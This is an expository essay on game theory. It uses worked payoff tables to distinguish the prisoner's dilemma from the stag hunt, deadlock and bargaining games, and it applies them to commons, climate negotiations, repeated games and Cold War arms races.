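Two neighbouring countries each have a coal region and a farming region, and each country decides whether to close its coal plants. When a country closes its plants, its coal region loses 3, while the cleaner air benefits its own farming region by 5 and the neighbour's farming region by 2.

| Payoff within one country | Both close (R) | Only the neighbour closes (T) | Only this country closes (S) | Neither closes (P) |
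|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal region | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Farming region | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Going by each country's total payoff, the two countries are in a harmony game, and each should close its plants whatever the other does. But if the coal regions control both governments, neither country will close anything. Those regions have no interest in the neighbour's plants, and would keep burning coal even if they were certain that the neighbour was about to stop. An analyst who treats each country as one player sees two states passing up a gain of 4 each, and may well diagnose a prisoner's dilemma in which each is waiting to enjoy the other's clean air.

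Trust between the governments would therefore not help, but an election or compensation might. If the farming region paid the coal region 4 to close the plants, each region would gain 1 overall, even if the neighbouring country did nothing.

An analyst can also mistake repeated dealings for a single round, and the players themselves can misread one another.

### Evidence that separates the games

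The most direct evidence of which game is being played is what one player does after the other has visibly committed to cooperating. The second player will then cooperate in a stag hunt but defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The first player must be unable to withdraw the commitment, and the second must know this before choosing. A promise that either side could break is a weak test, because a player in a stag hunt who doubts the promise may also defect.

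A player who cooperates in reply to a firm commitment to cooperate may be in a stag hunt or in a harmony game, in which the player would cooperate even with a sure defector. A player who defects in reply may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in chicken, or, like the coal regions, in a deadlock. Offering an enforceable agreement that binds both sides helps to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a deadlock. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would accept it if the alternative were mutual defection, but players in a deadlock would refuse.

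A player who expects to meet the same partner again may return cooperation to protect the relationship, even if defecting would bring a higher payoff today. That choice then reflects the payoffs of the whole relationship, which the analyst should not attribute to a single encounter.

Governments and firms rarely make commitments that clean. Sometimes an analyst can estimate T without observing anyone's choices, by working out how many fish a second boat would catch or how much salt one farm's pumping would let in. This gives only the given payoffs, but it is better than deducing them from the failure to cooperate. Asking the parties is easier but less reliable, because a state that intended to exploit its rivals' restraint would have good reason to say it only feared being exploited.

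### The commons

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Later writers often modelled the story as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Runge reports that the economist Partha Dasgupta objects that extra cattle cost their owner something, so a herdsman has a reason to stop adding them at some point, and that open access may ruin only some of the users or none. Runge himself objects that no level of grazing is dominant. Even if he is right, each herdsman is still tempted to exceed an agreed limit, as in the earlier example of two herdsmen.

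Runge (1984) makes a better argument in *The Innovation of Rules and the Structure of Incentives in Open Access*, which considers a group deciding whether to obey a proposed rule, such as a limit on fishing. Each member's payoff depends on how many of the others obey. In a prisoner's dilemma, breaking the rule pays better however many others obey. Runge conjectured that in many fisheries, breaking it pays better only when few or nearly all of the others obey. Suppose ten boats fish the same bay and earn the following amounts, in pounds a day.

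| Other boats keeping the limit | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You keep it | 0 | 60 | 95 | 104 | 107 |
| You break it | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 110 |

If nobody else keeps the limit, a skipper who keeps it loses £20 a day. Once three others keep it, he does better to join them. But if all nine others keep it, he makes £3 more by breaking it. The bay therefore has two equilibria, one in which nobody keeps the limit and one in which nine of the ten boats do.

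Restraint by nine boats is stable but restraint by all ten is not, so this, like the £3 footbridge, is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor Sen's assurance problem. Runge's practical conclusion still holds. In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to coerce the skippers, whereas here information and organisation may be enough to get the first few skippers to hold back, and most of the rest will follow.

Runge said that only evidence could show whether real fisheries are like this. He mentioned field research in progress in which resource users were asked how many people must cooperate before the cooperators come out ahead, and at what point it becomes acceptable to defect. The answer to the first question cannot settle the matter, because in a many-player prisoner's dilemma a large enough group of cooperators is also better off than if everyone had defected, though each of them would do better still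 by leaving the group. A more useful question would be whether there is some number of cooperators at which a user would earn more by obeying the rule than by breaking it.

Bruns asks how little would have to change for one game to become another. He ranks each player's four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
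| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Concord (a harmony game) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the top two ranks turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and swapping the bottom two then turns the stag hunt into Concord. Chicken is one swap away from Concord. In the prisoner's dilemma, if only one herdsman's top two ranks are swapped, both still defect in equilibrium, just as when only one player felt guilt.

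Bruns suggests how to choose a game for a particular commons. The prisoner's dilemma may fit if an overgrazed pasture still yields a herdsman something, and more than he would get by holding back alone. Chicken may be better if overuse would destroy the resource altogether. He proposes the stag hunt if cooperation is best for everyone, for instance because careful grazing with controlled access is much more productive. But high productivity under careful grazing shows only that herdsmen do much better when all hold back than when all overgraze (R is well above P). In a stag hunt, each must also do better by holding back with the others than by overgrazing while they hold back (R is above T). This may not be true of a well-managed pasture, because an extra cow may do best there.

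Analysts disagree about commons partly because they look at them at different times. Hardin's pasture has no rules, while Bruns points to research that has often found users making their own rules and sustaining the resource. A rule with penalties lowers the temptation payoff, T, so the same herdsmen can be in a prisoner's dilemma before they adopt it and in a stag hunt afterwards. Bruns adds that the stag hunt can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma if enforcement weakens. If nobody on a well-run commons wants to break the rules, that may be because the rules work, so it does not show that the original conflict was only apparent.

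### Climate negotiations

Many writers also treat climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma. DeCanio and Fremstad set out every alternative for two countries that each choose either to abate their emissions or to pollute. If each country ranks the four possible outcomes without ties, there are 144 distinct games. They kept the 25 games in which both countries prefer mutual abatement to mutual pollution and each country's pollution harms the other.

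| Kind of game | Number | Equilibrium | Does either country gain by polluting while the other abates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 8 | Both abate | No |
| Stag hunt | 1 | Both abate, or both pollute | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma and two close relatives | 3 | Both pollute | Yes |
| Chicken and four relatives | 5 | One abates and the other pollutes | Yes |
| "Unhappy" games | 6 | One abates and the other pollutes | Yes |
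| Cycle | 2 | None, unless countries choose at random | Yes |

There is a joint gain in all 25 games, because DeCanio and Fremstad required one. It is stable in only nine. If somebody proved tomorrow that climate policy was not a prisoner's dilemma, 24 games would remain, and in 15 of them at least one country would still be tempted to pollute while the other abated. (The counts say nothing about how likely each game is.)

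One of the unhappy games shows what such a case might look like. Rich countries do best to abate and poor countries, which put growth first, do best to pollute, whatever the other group does. DeCanio and Fremstad thought this game might fit the way the two groups talk past each other in negotiations. More trust would not change the poor countries' choice, and DeCanio and Fremstad looked instead to some mixture of payments and coercion.

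They favoured the stag hunt as a model. They reasoned that any of the largest emitters could eventually destabilise the climate by itself, since in 2009 the United States produced 18 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from energy use and China 25 per cent. A great power that polluted while the others abated would gain a short-term advantage but then suffer the catastrophe along with everyone else. If its government took that risk seriously enough, it would prefer mutual abatement. This resembles the case in which either farm can let in the seawater. In a response to the paper, Madani (2013) agreed that the prisoner's dilemma might not be the best description.

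The argument is weaker for small countries, whose emissions make little difference to their own climate. Even for large countries, it depends on governments having only two choices. A government that cut its emissions slightly less than it had promised would add only slightly to its own risk and might save a lot of money. Great powers could therefore still be tempted to fall short of their promises, even if none wanted to abandon abatement altogether.

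DeCanio and Fremstad also inferred the type of game from governments' behaviour. Because 20 years of negotiations had made little progress, they thought climate policy was unlikely to be one of the eight games without conflict, where agreement should be easy. They contrasted it with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which may have succeeded because abatement was the dominant strategy for most industrialised countries. But they also suggested that the main barrier on climate might be that governments do not grasp the danger. If so, governments could fail to agree even in a game without conflict, and the slow negotiations would not rule out such a game.

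Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026), in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, tried to identify the game from carbon dioxide emissions between 1850 and 2022. They modelled the world as two blocs, each gradually shifting towards the choice with the higher payoff, and assumed that emissions rise in proportion to defection. The prisoner's dilemma predicted the record much better than the stag hunt. When the blocs could differ, it scored 158.5 on their measure, against 76.6 for the stag hunt. They concluded that the climate problem was more likely free riding than a failure of coordination.

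Much of this result comes from the starting point. Emissions were low in 1850, so the best-fitting model has each bloc cooperating more than 98 per cent of the time that year. The advantage of defecting is temptation multiplied by the other bloc's chance of cooperating, plus fear multiplied by its chance of defecting. With a 98 per cent chance of cooperation, a temptation of −0.3 and a fear of 1, the advantage is −0.294 + 0.02, or about −0.27, so defection would die out and emissions would never rise. A stag hunt with any substantial loss from defecting on a cooperator therefore cannot fit the data. But emissions were low in 1850 because most of the world had not industrialised, not because governments were restraining themselves for one another's benefit. The growth in emissions since then therefore doesn't show that anyone was tempted to stop cooperating.

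The emissions record also could not distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from chicken. When Banihashemi and colleagues modelled the two blocs as identical, the two games scored almost exactly the same.

All of these models treat a country or a bloc as one player. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the usual account is wrong to do this, and that the main obstacle to climate policy is conflict within countries over who gains and who loses. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and judged the evidence for the free-riding model weak relative to its influence.

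According to Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, Aklin and Mildenberger took that model to predict that countries would make their policies depend on other countries' policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger found neither pattern in the record. Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, and that the tests were therefore uninformative.

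A small example supports the reply. Suppose each of two countries gets a benefit of 12y − y² from emitting y units, and each unit emitted by either country does 2 worth of damage to each of them. A country that ignored the damage would emit 6. One that counts only the damage to itself emits 5, whatever the other does. If both emit the same amount, they are best off at 4. With 4 as cooperation and 5 as defection, T, R, P and S are 17, 16, 15 and 14, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet each country has already cut its emissions from 6 to 5 without a treaty and without considering its neighbour.

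A lack of reciprocity is better evidence against a stag hunt. A player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma has no reason to respond to what others do, while a stag hunter who believes the others will cooperate does better by joining them. Pledges under the Paris Agreement do not establish that countries reciprocate. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that other countries' pledged cuts were between 2.5 and 10.8 times as large as those of the United States, but this ratio does not show that the American pledges caused the others, and, as Rhodium Group noted, pledges are not cuts.

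Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their position. Banihashemi and colleagues think that the two accounts are compatible, because domestic conflict may be the means by which the incentive to free ride takes effect. That could be true in some countries, but the accounts still predict different things. If free riding is the obstacle, penalties on countries that don't abate should change policy by making free riding more expensive. If the obstacle is domestic, policy should change when power moves from one group to another or when somebody compensates the losers, even if other countries do exactly what they did before. (A trade penalty might work in both cases, if it turned exporters against the coal industry.)

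Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection leaves free riding possible but provides no evidence for it. Even if Aklin and Mildenberger are right, it does not follow that countries have overlooked a shared interest. The people who would lose from abatement may prefer a world in which nobody abates. A government that answers to them could trust every other signatory completely and still refuse to sign.

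## Repeated dealings and disagreement over terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another of Hume's stories, about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in, so he does not help, and both lose their harvests. He would be right to expect no help if this were their last harvest together, but if they will still be neighbours next year, the first farmer has a reason to return the favour, because he will want help again. An analysis of the payoffs from a single harvest leaves that reason out.

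### From one round to many

Suppose that T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the players meet for another with probability d. If d is 0.8, they play five rounds on average.

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule for what to do next, whatever has happened so far. Two strategies are enough to show the effect of repetition. One is the trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects. The other is to defect in every round.

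The second round takes place with probability d, the third with probability d², and so on, so a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1/(1 − d) on average. Two trigger players cooperate throughout and get 3/(1 − d) each. A player who always defects against a trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

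Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The same condition applies to a player who cooperates for a few rounds and then defects, because the calculation is the same in every round. At d = 0.8, the totals are as follows.

| Your expected total | The other uses trigger | The other always defects |
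|---|---|---|
| You use trigger | 15 | 4 |
| You always defect | 9 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt between strategies. Against a trigger player, trigger earns 15 and constant defection earns 9. Against a constant defector, trigger earns 4 and constant defection earns 5. If p is the probability that the other player uses trigger, trigger is worth using when 6p is at least 1 − p, which means p must be at least 1/7. This minimum is the required confidence, and it falls quickly as d rises.

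| d | Both use trigger | You exploit trigger | Both always defect | You are exploited | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | None is enough |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 1/17 |

The repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma in the top row. In the other rows the dilemma is only apparent, although defecting on a cooperator still brings in 5 instead of 3 on any one day. The hunters in Matrix 2 had no such temptation, even in a single hunt. The players here can resist it only because they expect to meet again and each can see what the other did.

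### The shadow of the future

Skyrms finds this argument in Hobbes, who was answering a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever he gains by it. Hobbes's answer was that nobody would knowingly accept such a man into a society formed for peace and defence. Skyrms uses the payoffs of Matrix 1 (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1) and a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. On average, two trigger players then get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. A player who exploits a trigger player gets 7, and the trigger player gets 4.

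That is only just a stag hunt. A player loses 0.5 by exploiting a trigger player and 1 by being exploited, so he needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other player will cooperate before cooperating himself. Someone who thought the other player equally likely to do either would defect. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt without solving it. Hobbes's reply should therefore persuade a fool to cooperate only if he believes that the people around him will cooperate too.

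The trigger strategy is about as old as the formal study of the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, recounts a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two people play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Both cooperated in 60 of the rounds and both defected in 14. Flood took this as evidence against Nash's equilibrium theory. Nash replied that the players had really been playing "one large multimove game", and described a pair of trigger strategies that would be an equilibrium if the game had no fixed end.

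Later experiments broadly support treating the repeated game as a stag hunt. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the results of 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, most of whom played a series of repeated games with different partners. By the seventh game, 14 per cent cooperated in the first round if d was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. If d was high enough, 49 per cent did, so about half still defected.

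The sucker's payoff, S, helps to explain why. It does not appear in the condition for d, yet subjects cooperated less when S was lower. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d at 0.75, the required confidence is 20 per cent. If S were −15 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but the required confidence would be 80 per cent. Very few subjects cooperated in one experiment in the survey that used a game with these proportions, although people who worried only about temptation would have treated it like the first game.

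### Demski's two claims

In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Abram Demski argues that repetition is only one of several reasons an apparent prisoner's dilemma may be a stag hunt. People who defect may get a reputation for it. The parties may be able to sign enforceable contracts. They may also know a good deal about how the others think (computer programs could read one another's code). In each case mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium, though nobody can bring it about alone.

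One reader objected that people can repeat a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, so repetition could not be the difference between them. Demski answered that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a different game from a single one, with its own strategies and equilibria, and that the repeated game is the one that resembles a stag hunt. The table of totals supports this, but the resemblance is loose, because a trigger player who meets a defector loses one round and then protects himself, while a man who waits alone for a deer loses the whole day. Demski compares the trigger player's situation to a stag hunt in which you can still go after a hare when your partner fails to turn up.

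If partners risk so little by trusting each other, lack of trust is a poor explanation for why some fail to cooperate year after year. Demski's second claim offers another explanation. He thinks that most stag hunts involve several stags and that the hunters disagree about which to hunt.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma contains such a disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob have payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with d at 0.8. Alice announces that she will defect every third round, that Bob must always cooperate, and that she will defect forever if he does not. Over a long relationship, she would average 3⅔ a round and he would average 2. Bob would prefer the 3 that each gets from full cooperation, but 2 is better than the 1 he gets from mutual defection, and he does best to accept if he believes the threat. Bob could make the same demand of Alice. If both make this demand and carry out their threats,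 each ends up with 1 a round.

The folk theorem is a general result of this kind. Roughly, it says that if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. Skyrms points out that repetition leaves the players with a bargaining problem, since infinitely many of these equilibria are Pareto efficient and the players rank them differently. Alice and Bob might settle on full cooperation because it treats them alike, but parties who differ in size, wealth or need may have no arrangement that both regard as equal.

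### Two agreements that both sides would keep

Two villages fish the same bay, and the fish need one season a year to spawn undisturbed. Either spring or autumn would do, as long as both villages stop fishing at the same time. The eastern village earns most in autumn, and the western in spring. The table gives each village's yearly payoff, with the eastern village's first.

| | West stops in spring | West stops in autumn | West never stops |
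|---|---|---|---|
| East stops in spring | 6, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| East stops in autumn | 1, 1 | 4, 6 | 1, 2 |
| East never stops | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both villages gain from either closure, and neither would break one. Under a spring closure the western village gets 4, and it would get only 2 if it kept fishing. But if East will accept only spring and West only autumn, both will fish all year and get 2 each. This is the battle of the sexes with the added option of staying out. Hampton saw the battle of the sexes in goods provided in a single step, and Demski's example is two friends who want to meet but prefer different pubs. Each village may be sure that the other would honour an agreement, so the assurance that two stag hunters need would not help.

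Suppose the villages expect to share the bay for ten more years. If West accepts a spring closure now, it gets 4 a year, or 40 in all. If it holds out for a year and East then gives in, it gets 2 + 9 × 6 = 56. If East does not give in and West accepts the spring closure a year late, West gets 2 + 9 × 4 = 38. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance that East will give in is more than one in nine. East can make the same calculation, so both may hold out.

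If they expected to share the bay for only three years, the chance would have to be more than one in two. A longer future makes delay more tempting here, although it made cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The villages could also close the bay in spring one year and autumn the next, for an average of 5 each. That works because the payoffs in the two seasons are the same with the villages swapped. If the western village had twice as many families to feed, it might want autumn closures two years out of three, and the villages would disagree again.

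### Bargaining first and enforcing afterwards

In political science, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) presents a formal model of this problem. Earlier scholars had asked whether a given issue, such as trade or arms control, was a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Fearon argued that nearly every issue involves both problems. States must first agree on one of many possible deals, which they rank differently. They must then enforce it, which is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

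In Fearon's model, two states hold out for different deals until one gives way. Suppose the winner's deal is worth 1 a year to the winner and 0 to the loser, and each state loses 5 a year until they agree. If both discount the future at 10 per cent a year, then in the least efficient equilibrium they have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. The average delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so at 5 per cent it would be two years. Patient states hold out longer because they have more to gain from the better deal and lose less by waiting for it.

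The result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. Fearon notes that if states can propose any division and know each other's payoffs, the standard models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long delays become possible again, because a state may hold out to show that it can wait. Some models with this kind of uncertainty still predict quick agreement, so we can't tell from the theory alone how common such delays are.

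The history of trade talks fits the argument fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Until then, each had reason to hope that another would give way. Fearon also observes that governments frequently reach short-term agreements, such as deals to support a currency, while territorial disputes and civil wars, in which a settlement would bind the parties for a long time, often drag on. He offers these as broad comparisons because he had no good way to measure how heavily leaders discount the future.

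A long standoff can also mean that no deal would benefit both sides. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Fearon infers that Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected better terms later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an unconstrained race to any agreement they could conceivably get, which would make the race a deadlock. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading of him, but a refusal to sign is consistent with both explanations.

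### When repetition does not remove the temptation

In theory, repetition should not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both will. Their choices in the round before it then can't affect the future either, so both will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One reader of Demski's essay argued that since everybody dies, this should apply to all human dealings. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is uncertain, and that if the number is known but very large, cooperating is nearly a best reply.

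With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and exactly 100 rounds, two trigger players get 300 each. The best reply to a trigger player is to cooperate 99 times and then defect once, for 302. Many people would not bother to work that out for a gain of 2, or would not expect their partner to. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the details of the game affected how much people cooperated at the start, although the backward reasoning always predicts defection. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation falls close to zero in the last round of such games. A known end seems to threaten cooperation most when the final round matters more than the earlier ones.

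A more serious failure occurs when one defection can make retaliation impossible. Fearon gives the example of factions in a civil war that agree to share power. If one of them seizes the state, it may weaken the others so much that they can never punish it. Suppose a successful defector could go on taking 5 in every round. At d = 0.8 that would be worth 25, against 15 for cooperating. Defecting would be worth more at every value of d, because 5/(1 − d) is always greater than 3/(1 − d). The difference grows as d rises, so a faction that expects a long future has more reason to seize the state.

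The players must also be able to detect defection. Suppose a trigger player takes k rounds to discover a defection and cooperates until then. The defector collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At d = 0.8, the condition holds for a delay of three rounds, since 0.8³ is 0.512, but not for four. If nobody ever discovers defections, the players face the prisoner's dilemma again.

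Arms control shows how much the ability to detect violations can matter. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and there was little serious bargaining over arms. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could easily detect the other's tests. According to Fearon, reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles, and the hard question then became who would give way on the numbers.

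Imperfect information does not always prevent cooperation. In several of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, subjects saw only an unreliable signal of what their partner had done, and many still cooperated at first. They tended to overlook a single bad signal or to resume cooperating after a period of punishment, whereas a strict trigger player would do neither. In some of these experiments, though, few pairs were still cooperating at the end.

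### How many cases are "most"?

Demski supports the word "most" with general arguments rather than a count. One reader tried to test the claim by taking five standard examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma and asking which game fitted each best.

| Case | Reader's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Climate negotiations | Choice among agreements | Countries negotiate repeatedly, and the wording favours some over others |
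| Personal relationships | Choice among agreements | Partners deal with each other repeatedly, and either can usually leave |
| Cold War nuclear arms race | Choice among agreements | Treaty followed treaty, and each side preferred different limits |
| Advertising by rival firms | Prisoner's dilemma | The law generally forbids the firms to agree on restraint |
| Doping in sport | Mixed | Each athlete faces a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, but people must negotiate the rules |

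The reader gave Demski four out of five, after first considering only half a point for the doping case. That case supports a different claim, that people can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on an enforcer. Each athlete would still be tempted to dope if the testing stopped. Without the doping case, the score is three out of five.

The reader also judged the cases mostly by whether the parties meet again, have reputations to protect or can make contracts, without estimating payoffs. Meeting again is not enough, since the game with d at 0.4 was still a prisoner's dilemma. The climate verdict assumes that each government would gain from some available agreement, but a government that answers to its coal regions might not.

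Famous examples may be a biased sample. Fearon points out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they could not enforce. A list of well-known negotiations will therefore contain many disputes over terms and few cases in which fear of cheating prevented any talks. Demski shows that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can become a problem of trust or of bargaining, but neither those arguments nor five cases can establish how often this happens.

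## Arms races in which each side misreads the other

A government that turns down an arms treaty may be holding out for better terms, or it may simply prefer the race. It may also want mutual disarmament more than anything else, and refuse because it wrongly believes that its rival would rather arm alone. The psychologist Scott Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, calls it a perceptual dilemma when two governments are both in this position. He sets three conditions:

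1. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome.
2. Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms.
3. Each believes that the other's favourite outcome is to arm alone.

The first two conditions make the situation a stag hunt, because a side whose best outcome is R and whose worst is S ranks R above T and P above S, however it ranks T and P. The third condition is that each side holds a belief about the other's payoffs, and that belief is false if the first condition holds.

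### How two peaceful states come to arm

States A and B each choose between reducing their weapons (cooperating) and arming (defecting). Each matrix below gives one state's ranking of the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

**Matrix 4: A's own ranking**

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A reduces | 4 | 1 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

**Matrix 5: B's own ranking**

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
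| A reduces | 4 | 3 |
| A arms | 1 | 2 |

**Matrix 6: the ranking that A attributes to B**

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A reduces | 3 | 4 |
| A arms | 1 | 2 |

B makes the same mistake about A, and thinks that A would most like to arm while B reduces.

A uses Matrix 6, which has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, to predict what B will do, and concludes that B will arm whatever A does. In A's own matrix, A would then get 1 for reducing and 2 for arming, so it arms. B reasons in the same way about A and arms too. Each gets 2, although if both had reduced, each would have got 4 and neither would have wanted to arm instead.

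Both governments reasoned correctly from a false belief. Each predicted that the other would arm, and both did, so the result seems to confirm the belief.

Plous's third condition is not quite enough to produce this result. A must also believe that B would rather arm than disarm alone. If A thought B had the payoffs of chicken, A would expect B to disarm when A armed, and could not be sure that B would arm. The extra assumption seems safe for nuclear rivals, since few people think a superpower would choose to be the only one without weapons.

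A may arm without being certain that B is an exploiter. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, reducing is worthwhile for A only if B is at least 50 per cent likely to reduce. A will therefore arm if it thinks B probably has the ranking in Matrix 6, even if it is sure that a peaceful B would reduce.

Two stag hunters who know each other's payoffs can at least believe each other when they say they would like to hunt stag. In a perceptual dilemma, that statement doesn't reassure A, who expects an exploiter to say the same thing. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) would call A's doubt mistrust, which it defines as uncertainty about the other side's type, such as whether the leaders of Athens really wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It reserves "misperception" for misreading an action, as when Sparta blames the leaders of Athens for something a low-level commander did. Plous's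 two governments see each other's weapons accurately but misjudge each other's motives.

### The surveys

The idea dates from the last decade of the Cold War. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with a review of American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the nuclear arms race might be best described as a perceptual dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same payoff table in mind, but Plous thought that the superpowers had different tables in mind and that both tables were wrong.

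The diagnosis depends most on the Soviet evidence, which is the hardest to trust. The American evidence is stronger because it comes from senators, who vote on treaties and defence budgets, whereas Plous had to rely on the surrogates and the declarations for the Soviet side. If the surrogates were wrong, and Soviet leaders most wanted to arm alone, then a senator who feared this had read them correctly. The United States would have been a stag hunter facing an opponent with prisoner's dilemma preferences, which is the game formed by Matrices 4 and 6. The only equilibrium in that game is for both to arm, so better understanding would not have helped.

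A government's declarations are weak evidence of whether it is peaceful. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be peaceful or an exploiter. Suppose also that every peaceful government calls for mutual disarmament, and that 95 per cent of exploiters do too, because they lose nothing by it. After hearing such a call, the observer should raise the probability that the government is peaceful from 50 per cent to about 51. Politicians may be more candid in answering a researcher's questionnaire than in a speech, but they have reasons to sound peaceful there as well.

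Another problem with asking each side about itself and its rival is that people tend to think well of their own country's motives and badly of an enemy's. If two states were both exploiters, their officials might well say that their own side wanted mutual reductions and that the other side wanted to arm alone. Officials in a perceptual dilemma would give the same answers. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what each state would do if the other actually reduced its arms.

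Outsiders have less reason to flatter either superpower. An Australian survey published in 1990 collected views of the two nations from federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, army groups and peace groups. The groups differed, but respondents more often described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. They often saw both nations as aggressive, and they thought nuclear war was not unlikely.

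For his 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders, and he presented the results as evidence for the perceptual dilemma. It isn't clear why these results conflict with those of the earlier Australian survey. That survey included soldiers and business people as well as politicians, and opinions of the Soviet Union may have been changing quickly at the time. Neither group had access to the leaders' private rankings. Their answers show how the arms race looked to informed people elsewhere, which is weaker evidence than honest answers from Soviet leaders would have been.

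There is also little other research to check these surveys against. In a systematic map of research on what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons, Kause (2026) found renewed interest but limited progress beyond occasional one-off studies.

By 1993 Plous accepted that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma had since become the more accurate model. This makes the theory more modest, and also more plausible, because it suggests how the misreading could have arisen. A real dilemma could turn into an apparent one without any visible change in behaviour. Suppose that Soviet leaders would have exploited American restraint in 1960 but no longer wanted to in 1985. An American official who distrusted them in 1960 would have been right. If both sides went on arming, the official would have seen no evidence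 over the next 25 years that this belief was out of date.

### Misjudging one's own public, and one's rivals

More recent studies have much larger samples, but most of the evidence on foreign-policy elites concerns a different kind of misjudgement. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 to compare what 4,852 American officials, academics, journalists and other foreign-policy professionals thought the American public wanted with what 13,687 members of the public said they wanted. The surveys covered 24 questions, such as whether to send weapons to Ukraine.

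The elites were close to the truth on only one of the 24 questions. The correlation between actual public support for a policy and the elites' average estimate of it was 0.06, whereas comparable studies of domestic issues have found correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. Most of the errors made the public seem more inclined to withdraw from the world than it was. On average, 78 per cent of the elites underestimated public support on questions about engaging with the world, and 93 per cent overestimated it on questions about withdrawing.

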